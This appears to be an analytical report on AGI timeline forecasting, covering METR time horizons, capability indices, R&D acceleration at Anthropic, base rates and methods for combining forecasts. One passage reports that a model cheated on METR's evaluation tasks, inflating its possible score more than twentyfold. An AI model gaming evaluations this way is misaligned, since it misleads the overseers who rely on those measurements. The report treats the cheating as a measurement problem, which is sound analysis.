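The grades reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Training compute has a high grade because people can measure it, but it may grow quickly whether AGI is five years away or thirty. The high grade for the shift towards earlier dates seems too high, since forecasters read one another's work and, according to the review, their shared networks can lead to shared errors. The grades are also judgements made without a scoring formula, in a text drafted mostly by language models.

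The review also gives mixed advice on triggers. Its summary recommends explicit ones, but a later chapter cautions against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that researchers had designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these. Experts disagree about what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A trigger that only requires people to reconsider a decision largely avoids this problem. The ministry could commit to reviewing its degree places within a month of AI's time horizon passing 7 hours, without committing to cut any.

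Different policies also need different kinds of trigger. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. They would tie help for displaced workers to observed changes in jobs and wages. But the necessary laws and budgets take years to put in place, so governments would have to start on them well before the job figures change.

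## The indicators forecasters now track

AI has already passed the education ministry's seven-hour trigger. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, and newer models have gone well beyond that. Time horizon is the best-known indicator that forecasters follow. They also track ability across many benchmarks, the money going into AI, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the share of AI research that AI now does. The last two bear most directly on whether progress will accelerate, but they are also the hardest to measure.

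### Time horizon

Time horizon is a proxy for what AI can do by itself, mainly in software and research engineering. Single benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show a long trend, so METR combined three sets of tasks and timed people on them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the tasks range from 66 single steps, which take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds each, to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

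METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If h is the horizon at 50% success, and k sets how steeply performance falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one-half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.58. With a curve this shallow, the model would still complete 39% of ten-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, so a forecaster who cares about reliable AI would have seen almost no progress in the same results.

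Forecasts from this series depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's January 2026 revision gave three estimates of it, each fitted to a different stretch of the data. Going from 12 hours to one working month (167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings (log<sub>2</sub>(167/12)).

| Data since | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date, counting from Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
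| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | about 196 days | 746 days | February 2028 |

The choice of starting year therefore moves the milestone by more than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

METR began to run out of hard tasks before the trend showed any sign of ending. The January revision raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. By the spring, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and METR considered measurements above that unreliable. When a model completes nearly every task, few tasks are close to the length at which it would fail half the time, so one or two extra failures can move the estimate by many hours.

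Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals a year and a half of progress.

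METR extended the series in November with new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing *The Information* in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 167 in a little over seven months. The 3.6-month doubling time, or 110 days, lies between the two faster values in the table, so the expected slowdown has not clearly appeared.

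Models did worse on the open-ended tasks in the update. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did this less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, links the gap to training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's original tasks could be checked this way. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. If automating AI research requires this kind of judgement, time horizon could reach a working month well before an Automated Coder, or anything more capable, arrives.

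### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a proxy for general ability. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' scores. The index can therefore compare two models scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models have scores on both. Once models score near the maximum on one benchmark, harder ones extend the scale.

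According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 16 points a year would double the horizon in just under four months, close to METR's own rate. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

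How fast an index rises depends partly on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, known as AECI. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, while Epoch AI's contains more advanced mathematics. He pays more attention to Anthropic's because coding matters more for starting a feedback loop in AI research. A run of mathematical breakthroughs could raise Epoch AI's index without bringing automated coding much closer.

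### Revenue, capital spending and interest rates

Revenue indicates how much useful work customers get from AI, and pays for more computing power. AI companies usually quote an annual rate, such as one month's sales multiplied by twelve. In late September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Press reports in mid-August had put its revenue at a little over $40 billion a year. Growth of around 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may have counted different things.

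Even accurate revenue figures can mislead a forecaster. Revenue may rise because more customers buy access to models that are no more capable, and price cuts can hide a large increase in use. Revenue data should improve now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, because listed companies have to publish their accounts.

Forecasters use capital spending to track the compute driver. Tom's Hardware reported that, after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. If hardware improves by 1.35x a year, 77% more money buys about 2.4 times as much computing power. That is well below the 4.2x yearly growth in training compute that CeSIA cites, so the largest training runs can keep growing at that rate only if developers train for longer or give them a growing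 share of the chips. The comparison is rough because the spending totals include buildings and the chips that serve customers. Spending plans also reflect managers' expectations of AI, which could be wrong.

Some economists look to the bond market for a forecast that AI companies do not control. If investors expected AI to make everyone much richer within a decade, they would have less reason to save today, and businesses would want to borrow more. Both would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard model,

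real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% and θ equal to 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Investors who expected a catastrophe would also save less. Low long-term rates therefore suggest that investors expect neither outcome soon. But government deficits, central banks and the borrowing that pays for data centres all move rates too, and investors may simply not have thought much about AGI. A rise of one percentage point would tell a forecaster very little.

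### Coding uplift

Uplift is closer to the feedback loop than any of these indicators because it measures how much AI already helps the people who build AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, randomly choosing whether to allow AI on each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84x. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, which would have been an uplift of 1.25x.

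Trials became harder to run as AI improved. METR's next study produced the low estimates in Kokotajlo's calculation, 1.04x to 1.2x. Developers in that study chose which tasks to include, and METR (2026) quotes one who avoided jobs that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has two such jobs and eight others that take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 80 hours to 40, an uplift of 2x. If the developer keeps the two long jobs out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.1x.

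Surveys cover all of a person's work, but they depend on people's own judgement, which was badly wrong in the first trial. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the answers very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

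A better survey would measure speed and value separately, as METR (2026) tried to do that May. A researcher who used to draw two charts for a project might now have AI draw twenty in the same time. She would be producing charts ten times as fast, but if the extra eighteen added little value, her research would have barely improved.

Counts of finished work avoid self-reports altogether. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and in a July note METR (2026) calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output. One of its models, the Cobb-Douglas function that economists use for production, multiplies coding and other work together, each raised to a power equal to its original share of the researcher's time. If coding took half the time before AI, and other work stays the same,

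uplift = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

All of METR's models gave an uplift above 2x. However, they assume that a line of code contributes as much as it did before 2025. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If half the new code adds nothing, an eightfold increase in code is effectively fourfold, and the uplift is 2x. The uplift also depends on how much of the researcher's time goes to coding. If that share is a quarter, eight times the code gives only 1.7x.

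### AI's share of AI research

Faster programmers do not necessarily mean faster AI progress, so forecasters would prefer to measure research as a whole. Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision. The index was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

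The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)). Any larger speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it reported no sustained twofold speed-up. METR reached a higher figure after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside examination of the speed-up so far.

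| Reading | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Whether research had sped up twofold for a sustained period | No |
| Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth of benchmark scores relative to the earlier trend | 1.7x |
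| METR, Anthropic's models | The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, all developers' models | The same, across the industry | 1.4x |
| METR, overall judgement | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would be no surprise) |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, examined records and held around 15 interviews. The team did not test the unreleased models itself. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it, since a model can start helping with research long before its public release. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newer, unreleased models. The baseline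 is the pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so doubling it means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

The 1.9x is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x under other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

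The lower figure for all developers makes the acceleration less certain. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration is a measurement error, while the second concerns the other companies. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

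METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. Ruling out training compute does not rule out their explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

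### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are the inputs simulation models need most. METR said it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but its understanding of them had changed several times during the project and it was not confident in that conclusion.

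Anthropic said the redactions were meant to stop other developers from using the information to speed up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap". In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis.

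Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress, and contrasted them with the data OpenAI had released. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all but wanted Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached any conclusion about it.

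Anthropic's public and private August reports differ in ways that show why such access matters. According to Brinsa, the private version put the speed-up just under 2x and described a figure above 2x as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one leading indicator in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The plausible range runs from 1.3x to 3x, which is too wide to support a claim as definite as "not yet by a factor of 2".

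### Naam's case against the benchmarks

METR's figures for Anthropic cover well-specified tasks, which Naam argues give a false picture of real work. In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often AI completed research tasks of different lengths inside the company, and in November it released a longer series. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Naam finds that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

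Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening.

The best reply is that METR times generally skilled programmers, while OpenAI's researchers are working in their own field, and Naam himself reports estimates that such experts can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing both gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or seven or eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate.

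Slow growth inside OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's series covers the work that an Automated Coder would have to do. But researchers choose which tasks to give an AI system, and as models improve they may hand over vaguer and more awkward tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. The comparison also covers only four months. Still, if the internal horizon keeps lagging through 2027, forecasts that extend METR's trend will probably prove too early.

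AI with a short horizon in real work could still have a large effect on research. METR heard at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by completing projects alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try many more ideas with AI's help. AI that reliably handles only short tasks could produce this effect, provided someone competent checks the results and decides what to do next.

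### Why the series go wrong

Saturation affects combined indices as well as single benchmarks. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A rise in score from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures, but a few faulty questions are enough to hide the improvement. Harder tasks help, but timing them is slow and expensive because someone has to spend days or weeks on each. Very long tasks also may not represent real projects. Metavert notes that month-long projects require collaboration, while METR's tasks test a model working alone.

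A developer can train to the test even without leaked answers. Training its models on thousands of programming tasks similar to METR's will improve their scores more than their general ability. Forecasters can guard against this by looking for gains on work that developers did not train for, such as the evaluation-design task in METR's November update.

Companies have reasons to overstate or understate their progress. Reporting fast progress helps a company that is about to sell shares, but a large enough reported speed-up can also trigger stricter requirements under its safety rules. Anthropic had both incentives in the autumn of 2026. METR took no payment for its assessment, which makes it more independent, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

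A measure can also stay accurate while its meaning changes. When people wrote every line, the amount of merged code was a reasonable proxy for programming effort. Now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code, the amount partly reflects how wordy the AI is. The meaning of the automation index could change too if researchers divide their projects into pieces that suit Claude, because Claude's share of the work would rise even if the projects took as long as before.

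In November OpenAI suggested a measure that might avoid some of these problems. thezvi reports that the company published the perplexity of its models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A value of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely options. The measure doesn't require timing humans or judging which tasks matter, though companies would have to use the same text for their figures to be comparable. It also leaves out everything models learn after pretraining, including through the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

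## Inside view, outside view and ways to combine them

The series that forecasters track, from time horizon to revenue, all describe AI itself. A forecaster could instead ask how long other ambitious technologies took to arrive, and would get a very different answer. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and Lifland gave it the same chance by the start of 2035. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses the record of earlier technologies, and the simplest version of its method yields a probability of less than 3% that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036. A forecaster who takes both kinds of reasoning seriously needs a way to combine them.

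### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. He asked everyone to estimate how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert thought about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average, although his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as the others. The team took another eight years to finish.

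Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in a 1993 paper on why managers forecast badly. The first estimates were inside views because each person had thought about the chapters still to write. The expert's second answer was an outside view, which in the paper's words "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and relies on the statistics of similar cases.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already described a way to use both in 1979. The forecaster finds the average outcome in a reference class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Then

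corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (intuitive estimate − class average)

If similar courses took eight years on average, the team's intuitive estimate is two years, and predictability is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8) = 6.2 years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a method he calls reference class forecasting. Planners collect the cost overruns of many similar projects and add enough to their own budget to cover a chosen share of those overruns. His 2004 guidance for the British government recommended adding 40% to a rail budget for a 50% chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. That year consultants applied the 57% to Edinburgh's planned tram line and estimated a cost of £400 million, compared with the promoters' £320 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, at a cost of £776 million,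 so the outside view had moved the estimate in the right direction but by far too little.

The Good Judgment Project provides evidence from a wider range of questions. According to Kokotajlo's 2019 review, the project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This does not prove that using comparison classes improved accuracy, because the tags were self-reported and better forecasters may have been more likely to look for comparison classes. The project's questions also mostly concerned geopolitics less than a year ahead. Kokotajlo notes that such events are somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict over five, ten or twenty.

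### No agreed reference class for AGI

Kahneman's expert knew of many teams that had done nearly the same job. There are no past AGIs, so forecasters have to choose something that AGI resembles, and they choose differently. One says that AGI is an ambitious technology, and most of those take many decades. Another compares it to the arrival of farming and of industry, each of which greatly sped up economic growth. A third says that it sounds like the prophecies of doomsday cults, which have always been wrong. All three can claim to be taking the outside view. Critics call this exchange "reference class tennis", because forecasters can answer any reference class with another and have no rule for deciding which is right.

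Kokotajlo had concluded in 2019 that forecasters of AI should use the outside view far more than came naturally. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he argued that people should stop using the term. He listed the things he had heard people describe as outside views:

- looking up how often similar events have happened
- extending a trend
- averaging several methods by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias
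- deferring to a survey or a market
- distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction
- stating a prior probability, even one that came from a hunch

Cotra's biological anchors model appeared on this list and also on his list of inside views.

Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved a reference class. He complained that reference class forecasting had earned a good reputation, and that other methods benefited from it by sharing the name. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a dataset or may only feel that the idea is weird, and listeners can't tell which from the phrase. Kokotajlo also objected to people who correct for one bias by intuition, since they choose the size of the correction themselves and rarely look for biases in the other direction. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and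 had no objection to any of the methods themselves. By this later standard, his own 2019 review had used the term too loosely. It treated an older tournament, in which simple extrapolations of each case's own trend beat every human expert, as strong evidence for the outside view.

One reviewer of *Taboo "Outside View"* replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes giving those up. The reviewer found the distinction useful and suggested that people ask each other what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger proposal. Another commenter thought the methods within each list did have something in common, because the outside methods rely on patterns and the inside ones on reasoning about mechanisms. That seems right, but it gives no reason to trust a pattern over a mechanism. The evidence from tournaments supports comparison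 with many close cases, and there are no close cases for AGI.

### A base rate built from failures

Davidson asked how much a forecaster could say with very little information. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that they had not yet built AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

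The oldest rule for such a problem comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. After n years of research without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1 in n + 2 that it arrives the next year. After the 64 years from 1957 to 2020, that chance is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Those probabilities were unreasonably high in 1956, and the same excess optimism makes the 2036 forecast too high.

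Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" that reflects how hard such projects usually are. If this is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n). (This uses his preferred setting for how quickly failures should change the forecaster's mind.) Multiplying the yearly chances of failure over the next k years, almost everything cancels, and

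P(success in the next k years) = k / (N − 1 + n + k)

His central estimate for the first-trial probability is 1/300. For 2021 to 2036, n is 64 and k is 16, so the chance of AGI is 16/379, or 4.2%. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, n rises to 70 and k falls to 10, and the chance for 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

Seventy years of failure lower the estimated yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because anyone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. The estimate depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson took from four reference classes.

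| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
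| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He considers the class with the best data the least like AGI. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% probability of AGI by 2036. Starting the count at a different date also changes the result. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting failures from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives 12%. The method therefore doesn't end reference class tennis, but anyone can now see how much each choice changes the forecast.

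### Years, researchers or compute

Counting in calendar years treats 1960 and 2020 as equally likely to produce AGI, although AI research had far more people and computing power in 2020. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far.

| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Preferred range |
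|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5% to 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 8% | 2% to 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 15% | 2% to 25% |

The researcher version gives a higher figure because a faster-growing field completes more trials. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole.

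The compute version is easier to follow in orders of magnitude. With the central settings that Davidson used to weigh compute against research, it works out at roughly

P(success) = g / (27 + f + g)

where f is the number of orders of magnitude by which the largest training run has already grown without producing AGI, and g is the growth still to come before the target date. He started from the computation that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude and spending on the largest run had risen to $4.6 million, so f was about 17.7. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and computation becomes another 100 times cheaper, g is 3.3 and the chance is about 7%. If the run costs $100 billion, g is 6.3 and the chance is 12% to 13%. His central 15% is higher because he averaged these results with three versions that use estimates of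 the computation in brains and in evolution.

If training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2020, the rate that CeSIA cites, then f in the same formula reached about 21.4 by the end of 2026. Another ten years at that pace would add 6.2 orders of magnitude and give AGI an 11% chance by 2036. If compute grows by half as many orders of magnitude, the chance is 6%. Counting trials in years instead of compute gives 2.6%, so the choice of trial changes the answer by a factor of two to four, even with the same history.

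None of these versions uses evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 Davidson listed this as a weakness that made the near-term probabilities of AGI too high, since the AI of that time was nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low, because AI can now finish some software tasks that take a person a week.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams and describes it as a sequence of independent trials, like repeated throws of a die with an unknown number of sides. One commenter called the method useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial" and that no one could sensibly assign a probability to one. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. A forecaster can start from the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, and the results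 then barely change if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success in these models starts near zero, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. These replies address the model's structure, but the 1/300 estimate is still only as well supported as the four reference classes behind it.

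### Error bars from other technologies

Researchers can test how well trends predict technology in general, even though they can't test a base rate for AGI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each point in the past, they forecast later costs using only the previous six years of data. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

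Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend:

log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + random shock

Shocks do not fade in this model. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's fall begins from the higher price. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m yearly changes in cost, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes. The two are equal when τ equals m, meaning the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. This gives some support to a rule of thumb that the AI Futures Project uses, which is to expect a trend to last about as long as it already has.

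The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it implies. The formula matched their size once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of the shock in one year to carry over into the next. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They used 33 years of data to predict the price of solar panels in 2030, allowing for the carried-over shocks but not for this slower progress. Prices had been falling by about 10% a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. The median forecast works out at about $0.15, with a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.20, and they put the chance that the price would not fall at about 5%.

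Dividing the typical error in log cost by the yearly trend gives the error in years, which a timeline forecast needs. For solar panels, one standard deviation on a 17-year forecast equals about ten years of progress. For transistors, whose cost fell much faster relative to its yearly ups and downs, it equals a little over three years. A forecaster who extends an AI trend by 17 years and states an error of a few months is claiming far more precision than these technologies allowed.

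These error bars apply only loosely to AI. The 13 products that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear power, whose cost rose, so their results describe technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond also needed units that keep their meaning over time, such as watts, and benchmark scores may not be stable in this way. Even with a perfect forecast of AI's time horizon, we still wouldn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

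### Rules for combining two forecasts

Suppose a causal model gives a milestone a 70% chance by some date and a base rate gives it 3%. A forecaster who trusts the model somewhat more gives it a weight of 0.6 and the base rate 0.4. Her final probability still depends heavily on how she combines the two estimates.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 3% | 43% |
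| Average the log-odds | 0.6 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.03/0.97) = −0.88 | 29% |
| Start from the base rate and adjust for evidence that is ten times as likely if the milestone is coming | 10 × 0.03/0.97 = odds of 0.31 to 1 | 24% |
| Discount the model for a 25% chance that it is badly wrong, and use the base rate in that case | 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 3% | 53% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if one of the two sources is right and the forecaster does not know which. If the model has a 60% chance of being correct and gives a probability of 70%, it contributes 42 percentage points to the average, whatever the base rate is. Statisticians call this weighted average a mixture. Discounting a model for unknown errors uses the same calculation, with the weight as the chance that the model contains no serious mistake.

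Averaging log-odds treats the two figures as noisy readings of the same quantity, and it gives extreme values much more influence than averaging the probabilities does. If the base rate were 0.3% instead of 3%, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 43% to 42%, but the log-odds average would fall from 29% to 14%. This sensitivity is a drawback when the base rate is a guess. The first-trial probabilities that Davidson considers defensible range from about 1/3000 to 1/50, and the resulting chances of AGI by 2036 differ by a factor of more than 20. A forecaster who averages log-odds should check how much the result depends on its least certain input.

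Philip Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust it, which is the third rule in the table. To do this, a forecaster must judge how strong the particular evidence is. Moving from 3% to 70% requires evidence that is about 75 times as likely if the milestone is coming as if it isn't. She can then ask whether evidence such as the trend in time horizon is really that diagnostic. She should judge the raw evidence and not count the model's 70% as evidence, because that figure already includes the modellers' own prior beliefs.

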